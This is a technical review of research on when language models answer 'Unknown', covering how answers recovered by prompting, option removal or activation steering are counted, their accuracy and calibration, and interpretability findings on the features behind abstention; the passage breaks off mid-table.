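# Prompting language models past "Unknown": whether the recovered answers are correct, well reasoned and well calibrated

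## What an abstention is, and how to count the answers recovered from it

An abstention is a reply in which a large language model (a program that learns from very large bodies of text and produces text in reply to a prompt) withholds an answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, such as "Unknown" or "I don't know". Developers want models to abstain because the usual alternative is a hallucination, a fluent and confident reply that is false. But models also abstain on questions they could have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention. Researchers have tried to overcome it by removing the "Unknown" option, telling the model that its first reply was wrong, asking again, and asking for step-by-step reasoning. These methods usually produce answers, but it is harder to establish how many of those answers deserve belief, and much of the difficulty lies in how they are counted.

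Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WAKENLLM*, gave GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, a list of facts and the hypothesis "Kendra is presidential". The facts are nonsense, so the model could rely only on logic. A certain eccentric waxes animalism and does not still Manzoni. From this it follows, in turn, that the eccentric is an adventure, that it entrenches meningoencephalitis, that a certain greenbottle is a thirstiness, and that Kendra is presidential. When the prompt offered only True and False, the model wrote out this chain and correctly answered True. When Unknown was also an option, it wrote that no listed fact calls the greenbottle a thirstiness, did not try to derive it, and answered Unknown. In the same conversation, the researchers then pointed out that the previous answer was Unknown, claimed that objective factors could settle the matter, and demanded True or False. The model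 answered True, using a partly different chain of reasoning.

That last reply is a recovered answer: a definite answer that the model gives, after some intervention, to a question on which it first abstained. It is also a forced answer, because the model had no way to abstain. Although the example is persuasive, this model's forced answers on this dataset were, overall, barely more accurate than coin flips.

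### Why a model replies "Unknown"

Sometimes the question is unanswerable, meaning that neither the given facts nor anything people know can settle it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets that contain such questions, which fall into six kinds: questions with no agreed answer, false premises, events after the model's training, matters of personal viewpoint, missing context and unclear intent. In one example, the owner of a dog on 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give her but leaves out the dog's weight, which is needed to work out the dose.

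*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies unanswerable questions differently, as incomplete, futuristic, incorrect or ambiguous. One of its examples asks what animal is at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. There is only a fruit-like design there, so pressing a model for a definite answer can only produce an error. The question becomes answerable if "animal" is changed to "fruit".

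In other cases the question has an answer, but this model lacks the knowledge or skill to find it. Abstaining is reasonable here too, because a definite answer would be a guess. Over-abstention is only the remaining case, in which the model abstains even though it could answer correctly.

*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes this distinction with a threshold ε, above 0.5 and at most 1, for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. If the probability is above ε under every phrasing of the question, the knowledge is "prompt-agnostic". If it is below ε under every phrasing, the knowledge is outside the model's boundary. Knowledge that passes the threshold under some phrasings but not others is "prompt-sensitive". *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, splits the unknown into what people know but the model lacks, and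 what nobody knows. Over-abstention is roughly the prompt-sensitive case, where a prompt with an added "Unknown" option is one of the phrasings that fail to produce the answer.

The definition is lenient on yes/no questions, though. A model that doesn't know the answer must still put at least half its probability on one of the two options, so if ε is just above 0.5, a slight, baseless lean towards the right option counts as knowledge. This will happen more often as a tester tries more phrasings.

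It can also be unclear whether a question is answerable. A second case from Ling and colleagues concerns Jack, who is "either a human or a phone", and the hypothesis that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The premises imply that Jack is a wage earner and therefore human. If "either ... or" rules out being both, Jack is not a phone and the hypothesis is false, which agrees with the dataset's label. If it allows both, Jack could be a human iPhone, and the right answer is "Uncertain". GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain", then "False" once the researchers removed that option. They treat the first answer as an over-abstention, partly because the model's reasoning describes a possible Jack who is not a phone. But that possibility shows only that the hypothesis does not follow from the premises, which is not enough to make it false. A careful annotator might reasonably put little weight on this item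 in either direction.

Asking a model why it answered "Unknown" does not settle which case applies. Ling and colleagues tried this on questions that all carried a True or False label, asking whether the model had abstained because the question was too difficult or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "objectively unanswerable" for 94.6 to 100 per cent of their abstentions, depending on the model and the dataset. Testers therefore have to infer the reason from what happens when they change the prompt.

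Refusals of harmful requests are a separate matter. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, discusses them in terms of human values rather than what the model knows.

Counting abstentions also requires a rule for recognising them, which is easy when answers come from a fixed list of labels. For free text, Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that refrains from directly answering, including replies that voice uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. They use another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to classify the replies, and it was correct on 88 per cent of a human-annotated sample. A 12 per cent error rate may be tolerable when two models differ by tens of points, but it is too high for measuring a change that affects three or four questions in a hundred.

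### Coverage, accuracy and confidence

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gives a definite answer to 70 and gets 56 of those right. Its coverage, the share of all questions that get a definite answer, is 70 per cent. Its selective accuracy, the share of definite answers that are correct, is 80 per cent. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is the product of the two, 56 per cent.

Prompting a model past "Unknown" raises coverage almost by definition. If the model keeps its earlier answers, plain accuracy cannot fall, because the abstentions scored zero. Selective accuracy will usually fall, since models tend to skip the harder questions. Ling and colleagues found that abstention was more frequent when the required proof had more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.32. A paper can therefore present the same result as a gain or a loss, depending on which accuracy it reports.

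Confidence is the probability that the model attaches to its answer, either stated in words or taken from its output probabilities. In the simplest picture of abstention, the model abstains whenever its confidence is below an abstention threshold. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives a batch of answers at 90 per cent confidence and nine in ten are correct, it is well calibrated on that batch.

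Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a model gets 48 of 60 answers right at 90 per cent confidence, and 22 of 40 right at 60 per cent confidence. Accuracy is 80 per cent in the first group, a gap of 10 points, and 55 per cent in the second, a gap of 5. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. An ECE calculated over ordinary and recovered answers together can hide poor calibration among the recovered ones.

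Discrimination is the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example above, AUROC is about 0.64. If the model had given all 100 answers 70 per cent confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated on average, with an ECE of zero, because 70 of them were right. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, so its confidence would not have helped in choosing which answers to trust.

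### Recovery accuracy from published totals

Recovery accuracy is the share of recovered answers that are correct. A paper that prints only coverage and selective accuracy, before and after a push, still permits an estimate of it. Write c0 and a0 for coverage and selective accuracy before the push, and c1 and a1 for the same quantities after it. Out of N questions, the model answered N·c0·a0 correctly before and N·c1·a1 correctly after, and the push added N·(c1 − c0) definite answers. If all the change in correct answers comes from the added ones, N cancels and recovery accuracy is

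m = (c1·a1 − c0·a0) / (c1 − c0)

The model in the earlier example gave 70 definite answers, 56 of them correct. Suppose a push raises its coverage to 100 per cent and lowers its selective accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent. The push adds 30 answers but raises the number of correct ones by only 15, from 56 to 71, so m is 50 per cent. On yes/no questions, that is no better than guessing at random, even though the fall in selective accuracy looks mild.

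The estimate assumes that the accuracy of the earlier answers doesn't change. If pushing the model to answer also makes it drop some correct answers, the formula attributes those losses to the recovered answers and m comes out too low, whereas if the earlier answers improve, m comes out too high.

The results of Ling and colleagues allow a check, because they include both the totals and a direct measurement. The researchers tested three commercial models on True/False problems from two datasets, the machine-generated FLD, which supplied the problem about Kendra, and FOLIO, which is written in ordinary English and supplied the one about Jack. Adding an "Unknown" option led the models to abstain on 34.5 per cent of the answerable questions and cut plain accuracy by 19.8 points. If the models always picked True or False when the prompt offered nothing else, removing the option adds 34.5 points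 of coverage and 19.8 points of correct answers, so m = 19.8/34.5, or about 57 per cent. When the researchers instead sent a follow-up message after each abstention to force an answer, 66.1 per cent of the answers were correct.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The totals compare two separate runs over the same questions. The direct figure comes from a second attempt, after a message tells the model that an answer exists and urges it to take more care, which could easily make it do better than on a first attempt. Answers to the other questions may also have changed between the runs. Ling and colleagues fitted a line through the six combinations of model and dataset and found that each ten-point rise in abstention went with a 5.6-point drop in accuracy, close to the 57 per cent from the totals. For a model that never had the option to abstain, the lower figure is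 probably the better guide.

### Taking out the lucky guesses

A forced answer to a True/False question will be right half the time even if the model knows nothing. The standard correction supposes that the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, always gets those right, and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Then m = k + (1 − k)/n, and solving for k gives

k = (m − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

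This is chance-corrected recovery. With two options it reduces to k = 2m − 1, the form that Ling and colleagues use. They found that 66.1 per cent of the forced answers were right. The correction lowers this to about 32 per cent, which is the share that reflected knowledge on this model of guessing. With four options, the same 66.1 per cent would have been corrected to about 55 per cent.

The correction matters most where recovery is weak. Across the six combinations, forced answers were right between 52.5 and 83.4 per cent of the time, so k ranges from 5 to 67 per cent. The lowest accuracy, from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD (the source of the Kendra example), is statistically indistinguishable from coin-flipping.

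Ling and colleagues nevertheless regard this pairing as their clearest single case against the view that the abstentions express genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on 69.4 per cent of the answerable questions although it had scored 61.9 per cent when it could not abstain. I think a sceptical reader could fairly object that correcting for guessing supports the uncertainty view instead. A model would score 61.9 per cent on two-way questions if it knew about 24 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, and it would then be right to abstain on about three quarters of the questions. The Kendra proof is real but may well be unrepresentative.

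The formula fails in several situations. If a model can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two, it will score 50 per cent, and k will be a third even though the model knows none of the answers outright. If 70 per cent of the correct labels are "True" and the model says "True" to everything, k will be 40 per cent. A model that reasons its way to the wrong label does worse than a guesser, which lowers k and can even make it negative. Free-form answers have no n. Setting 1/n to zero makes k equal to m, which is usually close enough, though a guess at a famous name or a small whole number will sometimes be right.

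For these reasons, the 32 per cent is not the "strict lower bound" that Ling and colleagues call it. The true share could be lower if the labels are unbalanced or the model favours one of them, and higher if the model misreasons consistently. The figure also counts questions that the model could answer on a second attempt, and it may not have had those answers when it first abstained.

### Where the answers go

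Pushing a model to answer produces more than recovered answers. In an invented example, a model gets 100 yes/no questions, 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable. It then gets a second prompt on every question, urging it to reconsider and give a definite answer if it can.

| Question and first reply | Number | Correct after the push | Wrong or false after the push | "Unknown" after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
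| Answerable, abstained | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Answerable, correct | 48 | 44 | 4 | 0 |
| Answerable, wrong | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 15 | – | 9 | 6 |
| Unanswerable, false definite answer | 5 | – | 5 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 57 | 34 | 9 |

The push turned 11 of 20 needless abstentions into correct answers, but the total number of correct answers rose by only 9, because the model also lost 4 answers that had been correct and fixed only 2 that had been wrong. Wrong and false answers doubled from 17 to 34, with unanswerable questions the largest single source of the increase, and selective accuracy fell from 74 to 63 per cent. A report that counts only moves from abstention to a correct answer would include the 11 recovered answers and omit these losses.

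The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. The 11 successes are 55 per cent of the needless abstentions, 65 per cent of the definite answers that replaced them, and 42 per cent of all 26 recovered answers, which include answers to unanswerable questions. The formula from totals gives 9/26, or 35 per cent, because the earlier answers got slightly worse, which violates its assumption. If the tester had sent the second prompt only for the 35 questions on which the model abstained, the earlier answers would not have changed and the formula would have given the correct 42 per cent. The nine new false answers would still have appeared, since a user does not know which of the 35 abstentions were justified.

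Kirichenko and colleagues measure abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. In the example, pushing the model to answer raises precision from 43 to 67 per cent but lowers recall from 75 to 30 per cent, so the model abstains on far too few of the unanswerable questions.

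Published figures suggest that most abstentions can be on unanswerable questions. The models that Ling and colleagues tested abstained on 85.1 per cent of the questions labelled "Unknown" and 34.5 per cent of the answerable ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 71 per cent of the abstentions would therefore be correct. Removing the "Unknown" option would turn all of these into false answers, and the recovery accuracy of 66 per cent, which comes from answerable questions alone, would fall to about 19 per cent.

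A conversion rate can also mislead when it combines answerable and unanswerable questions. In another experiment, Ling and colleagues selected questions that each model had failed and used guided stimulation on them, which means re-asking with a notice that the earlier reply was wrong and instructions on how to reason. They counted a conversion whenever the model reached the correct label, which for an unanswerable question is "Unknown". With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on FLD, a bare error notice converted 37.27 per cent of the selected questions in the first round, while the detailed instructions converted only 18.88 per cent. But the detailed instructions recovered more answers, converting answerable questions that made up 13.64 per cent of the selected set, against 10.65 per cent for the bare notice. The bare notice had the higher total because it converted more unanswerable questions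 to "Unknown".

An older practice avoids part of this by giving "Unknown" half a point on yes/no tasks. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) did so on three two-choice datasets, to simulate a random guess, and gave zero on datasets with open-ended answers. Under the half-point rule, replacing "Unknown" with a blind guess doesn't raise the score on average. On the 80 answerable questions in the table, the push raises the half-point score from 58 to 58.5, while plain accuracy rises from 48 to 57.

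Its drawback is that the accuracy figure doesn't show how many replies were abstentions. Yoran and colleagues report a score of 62.7 per cent for Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on the yes/no dataset StrategyQA, and say it gave replies such as "Unknown" or "It depends" to over 24 per cent of the questions. If all of those earned half a point, about 12 percentage points of the score came from abstentions, and the definite answers were right about two thirds of the time. Half credit also gives an abstention the same value as a coin flip, unlike scoring rules that penalise errors.

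## How a model decides whether to answer or abstain

What a push can achieve depends on why the model abstained. One account divides the decision into two stages: the model settles on a best answer and forms some confidence in it, and then compares that confidence with its abstention threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took this account from research on how people and animals judge their own decisions, and tested it on four language models. They write the probability of abstaining roughly as

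P(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ)

Here C is the confidence, T is the threshold, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When C equals T, the model abstains half the time. A large τ makes the boundary less sharp, so the model skips some questions on which it is confident and answers others on which it is not.

A prompt that pushes the model to answer can work in three ways. It can lower the confidence required to answer, as "give me your best guess" does, so the model gives the answer it already ranked highest. It can raise the model's confidence without giving it better grounds, as insisting that the question has an answer might. Or it can add information, such as a missing fact or a line of reasoning that the model had not worked through. Only the third gives the model a better basis for its answer. The other two produce roughly the answers that the model would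 have given without the option to abstain.

This suggests comparing a push with removing the "Unknown" option as a rough test. If the push makes the model right more often, it has probably added something. Otherwise, there is little reason to think it did more than move the threshold or the confidence. The follow-up message that Ling and colleagues used may pass, since their totals imply that it did better than removing the option.

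### A thousand questions with and without a way out

Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. A small model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

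In the first phase the models had to pick one of four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to the option it chose. They used a separate thousand questions to rescale these probabilities to match accuracy as closely as possible. In the second phase the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o answered 30.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 13.4 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6 per cent.

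If GPT-4o did equally well in both phases on the questions it went on to answer, the formula for recovery accuracy from totals gives (63.7 − 30.0)/56.6, or about 60 per cent. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation using the published counts for two open models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

| Model | Correct when forced (%) | Correct / wrong / abstained with the option (%) | Selective accuracy (%) | Estimated recovery accuracy (%) |
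|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 30.0 / 13.4 / 56.6 | 69 | 60 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 13.8 / 4.2 / 82.0 | 77 | 66 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 40.1 / 16.1 / 43.8 | 71 | 59 |

The fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 55.1 per cent when forced to answer and 41.6 per cent when allowed to abstain. Its published abstention rate is 27.2 per cent, but the coverage printed beside it implies 31.2 per cent. Recovery accuracy is about 50 per cent using the first figure and 43 per cent using the second.

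The assumption behind these estimates is only roughly true. GPT-4o's top choice among the four real options changed between the phases in 18 per cent of cases. If GPT-4o had originally got 33 points rather than 30 from the questions it later answered, recovery accuracy would fall to 54 per cent.

Correcting for blind guessing among four options, which would score 25 per cent, lowers GPT-4o's score from 60 per cent to about 46. That baseline is too low for these questions because a model can rule out some options without knowing the answer. For example, it can tell that Golden Gate did not win the Frank Rosenblatt Award without knowing anything about the award. If GPT-4o could always rule out one option and guessed among the other three, its corrected score would be 39 per cent. If it could always rule out two, the score would be 19 per cent. GPT-4o chose the similar option most often when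 it was wrong and the unrelated one least often, so it probably ruled out some options this way.

Even so, GPT-4o's abstentions were a surprisingly poor guide to which questions it could answer. It was right on 69 per cent of the questions it chose to answer, and would have picked the right option on about 60 per cent of those it skipped, although some of those picks would have been lucky.

Recovery accuracy rises with the abstention rate across the four models, from Gemma, which abstained least, to DeepSeek, which abstained on four questions in five. This pattern would result if each model had its own threshold for answering. A model with a low threshold skips only questions on which it has little to offer, so pushing it to answer should recover worse answers, on average, than pushing a very cautious model, which also skips many questions on which it has a fairly good answer.

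### What the abstentions depend on

Kumaran and colleagues tested several possible predictors of GPT-4o's abstentions. The first was its confidence in the first phase, before it had the option to abstain. The others were the question's difficulty (the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right with the options shuffled), how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia, and numerical summaries of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other predictor, and a ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

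The fitted threshold for GPT-4o was about 77 per cent, with a τ of about 20 points, which makes the boundary soft. By the formula, GPT-4o would abstain about 73 per cent of the time at 57 per cent confidence and about 27 per cent of the time at 97 per cent confidence. The threshold is also uncertain, because the 77 per cent comes from a regression that accounts for difficulty, while the coefficients printed for a regression on confidence alone put the point where GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain near 56 per cent. The fitted thresholds for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma were 74, 68 and 38 per cent.

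Confidence taken from output probabilities only partly explains when a model abstains. The researchers also showed each model its own first-phase answer and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These verbal ratings were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the output probabilities. Yet the ratings improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the output probabilities. Abstention therefore depends partly on a self-assessment that has little to do with whether the answer is right, which would help explain why the abstentions sorted the questions so badly.

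Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma abstains based on information about its own correctness that the two confidence measures miss. They trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal state just before it answered. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.59, and whatever it picked up beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. The same internal state contained something else that predicted abstention well, even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence, question difficulty and topic, but they could not identify it. The two-stage account is a good summary of the decision, but it leaves out part of what goes into it.

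The second-phase prompt added an option to abstain, along with a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. The warning was false, because every question had a correct option. A model that abstained may have been rejecting the four options rather than signalling that it did not know the answer, and the thresholds partly measure how each model responded to a very cautious instruction. With a milder prompt, GPT-4o would probably abstain less. If the threshold account is right, its remaining abstentions would be on questions where it was less confident, and recovery accuracy would be below 60 per cent.

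None of the four models is among the newest. The prompts asked for a single number with no reasoning, although DeepSeek often wrote more. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions. Their results therefore apply to models that abstain when given the option, and a model that almost never abstains may work differently.

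### Changing the confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention does not prove that one causes the other. The third phase tested for causation with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it processes a prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public.

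They built the vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. For each question, they measured the margin by which Gemma was more confident in its best answer than in abstaining. They chose 25 questions with wide margins and 25 with narrow ones, and averaged Gemma's internal state over each set. The vector is the wide-margin average minus the narrow-margin average. Adding it to Gemma's internal state should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident. The vector was at most 6 per cent of the size of the internal state.

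On 500 fresh questions, Gemma abstained 66.5 per cent of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. Without steering it abstained on about 28 per cent. Going from one extreme to the other raised coverage from 33.5 to 93 per cent and lowered selective accuracy from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. The same formula then gives

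m = (0.93 × 0.537 − 0.335 × 0.592) / (0.93 − 0.335) ≈ 0.51

About 51 per cent of the added answers were correct, if Gemma's other answers kept their accuracy. Correcting for guesses among four options lowers this to 34 per cent, and the caution about easily eliminated options applies here too. This range starts from a Gemma that the researchers had made unusually hesitant, so it is better evidence of the effect of confidence in general than of what happens when an ordinary model is pushed.

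With the strongest steering, Gemma answered about 50 per cent of all 500 questions correctly and still abstained on a few. It had scored 55.1 per cent on the full thousand when it had no way to abstain. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but steering had no visible advantage over removing the option to abstain. By the rough test above, steering elicited answers Gemma could already give and did not add knowledge.

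Steering might have raised Gemma's confidence, or it might have changed Gemma's policy by lowering the confidence at which it answered. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. They measured the confidence route by how much probability shifted from the abstention option to the best real answer. For the policy route, they fitted curves relating answer confidence to abstention with and without steering, and measured the gap between the curves at the same confidence. About 67 per cent of the effect went through confidence and 26 per cent through policy. The confidence share was about 71 per cent when they also controlled for question difficulty.

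This division is less clean than it looks from the percentages. Both the vector and the measure of the confidence route include the probability of the abstention option. Gemma abstains when that option has the highest probability, so moving probability away from it is almost by definition making Gemma answer. Almost any intervention that made Gemma abstain less would therefore seem to work partly through "confidence" on this measure. The two sets of questions used for the vector did differ more in Gemma's confidence in its answer (0.64 against 0.29 on average) than in its confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), which gives some support to the researchers' interpretation. The experiment gives strong evidence that a small change to the internal state can cause or prevent an abstention, but weaker evidence that the change is one of confidence alone rather than a general readiness to answer.

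### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Users can tell a model how sure to be before it answers, although they normally cannot add vectors to its internal state. In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the models to estimate silently the probability that their answer was right, and to answer only if the estimate was above a stated percentage. Otherwise, the models were to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The researchers varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

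The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and their first-phase confidence still helped to predict which questions they would skip. But they did not follow the threshold closely. A model that is 80 per cent confident should answer whenever the threshold is below 80. At that confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was about 46. The equivalent threshold was about 54 for Gemma, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek, so all four were too cautious at this confidence level, and only DeepSeek was close to 80. If a user asks GPT-4o to answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure, it will still withhold many answers that meet the condition.

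Each ten-point rise in the threshold increased the share of GPT-4o's definite answers that were correct by only about one point, which again reflects how weakly its abstentions track its errors. Lowering a stated threshold may therefore reduce selective accuracy less than a user would fear, at least on questions that all have answers.

A prompt's wording can matter more than the threshold it states. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that led Gemma to abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 per cent. Gemma can therefore apply a stated threshold, but this result does not show that it usually will.

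Confidence measured after such an instruction is hard to interpret. When Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's output probabilities under the threshold instruction, abstention depended almost entirely on those probabilities and hardly at all on the stated threshold. The instruction had already changed the probabilities. To tell whether a push lowered the threshold or raised the confidence, a tester therefore needs a measurement from before the push, such as the one in the first phase.

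### Names the model knows and names it does not

For questions about people, films or places, whether a model answers seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

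Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma, one feature responds to LeBron James and to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine". The same features separate known from unknown names across basketball players, films, songs and cities. They come from the base model, which has not yet been trained as a chat assistant. The later chat training, which teaches the model to decline questions it cannot answer, seems to reuse them.

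Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma abstain almost every time. Turning up the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced them greatly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the known-name feature was turned up. The effects were weaker in the other two models. The interventions were about twice the size of the model's internal state, far stronger than those of Kumaran and colleagues, so they are better evidence that the features can affect abstention than of how much they do so in ordinary use.

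The unknown-name feature also affects recall itself. To answer a question about a player, the model has to move facts stored with the name to the place where it produces its answer. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, do this. Turning up the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the player. The two stages are therefore not fully separate, because the signal that leads the model to abstain can also make the answer harder to retrieve. If some over-abstentions arise in this way, pushing the model to treat the name as familiar could improve its recall as well as make it answer more often. Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether ordinary prompts have that effect.

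Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they worked. The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a guess about an unfamiliar name. When a user asked the assistant the same thing as a question, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-name features that suppress this default, and the model answers "Basketball".

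When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-name features for Michael Batkin, which suppressed the default of abstaining, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. They got a similar result with a question that does have an answer. Asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model normally said it could not do so with confidence, but it made one up when they turned up the known-answer features. In both cases, suppressing the default stopped the model from abstaining, but the model had no fact to answer with.

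The default of abstaining can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His familiar name weakly activated some known-name features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model did not know the requested fact. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name features, the model eventually abstained. Recognising a name is therefore an unreliable sign that a model knows the answer. A model might also make the reverse error, abstaining on a fact it knows about an obscure person because the name looks unfamiliar.

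Neither team shows how often that reverse error happens. Ferrando and colleagues defined unknown names as those about which the model got everything wrong, so pushing it to answer could hardly have recovered correct answers about them. They discarded the names the model partly knew, where recovery is most plausible. Lindsey and colleagues describe a few selected cases and say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some of their interventions also failed. For example, turning up the unknown-name features did not make the model abstain when asked about Michael Jordan. Most of the effects needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

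A model's internal activity can also indicate a likely error even when the model goes on to answer. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered and found a feature whose activity before the answer distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unexplained matters. An outside system could use such a signal to decide which of the model's answers to withhold.

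### Judging whether a text contains the answer

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, built a system of this kind for a different sort of missing knowledge, where a question comes with a passage that may not contain the answer. They averaged the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, separately over passages with and without the answer, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then judged each new passage by whether the model's internal state lay past a threshold along this direction. Averaged over four datasets, this method was right 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent when they asked the model whether the passage was sufficient.

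Most of the gain came from the two datasets whose questions require combining several facts. On these, asking the model scored 59 and 54 per cent, barely above chance, while the direction scored 79 and 70 per cent. On SQuAD 2.0, which has simpler questions about a single passage, the two methods tied at about 86 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the direction, because half of the test passages were insufficient by design and Luo and colleagues set the threshold so that about half of the scores fell on each side. The model had to answer without that information. Its lower scores may therefore be partly due to a badly placed threshold rather than a worse judgement of the passage. If so, a different prompt could improve the replies without adding any information about the text.

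Changes meant to improve the answers can damage this signal. Luo and colleagues trained a small network to modify the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised the model's accuracy on a two-choice reasoning task from 51 to 73 per cent. But on a second dataset, the AUROC of the sufficiency score fell from 0.92 to 0.84, because the modification also altered the state from which they read the score. Another network, which reconstructed the original state, recovered 63 per cent of the loss. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell by less than 0.02. These are edits to a model's internals rather than prompts, but they show that a model can become better at answering while it becomes harder to read from its internal state when it should abstain.

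## Removing the "Unknown" option and forcing an answer

The simplest way to push a model past "Unknown" is to ask again and accept only a definite answer. A tester can send a fresh prompt that leaves out that option, or a follow-up message that rejects the abstention and lists the remaining answers. Neither method gives the model new facts, so its forced answers should show how often it could have answered correctly when it abstained. In the experiments below, recovery accuracy ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths, and much of that variation comes from the type of question and how cautious the model was initially.

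### Adding "Unknown" to True/False questions

The True/False experiments described earlier come from *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later rewrite of the WakenLLM study. Each model answered 500 problems from FLD and 500 from FOLIO, half of them true and half false, once with only "True" and "False" allowed and once with "Unknown" added ("Uncertain" for FOLIO). Adding the third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 points, and models abstained on an average of 34.5 per cent of the problems, but the effects differed greatly between the two datasets.

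| Model and dataset | Accuracy without the option (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Abstained (%) | Selective accuracy (%) | Estimated recovery accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88 | 58 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 94 | 57 |
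| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 76 | 56 |
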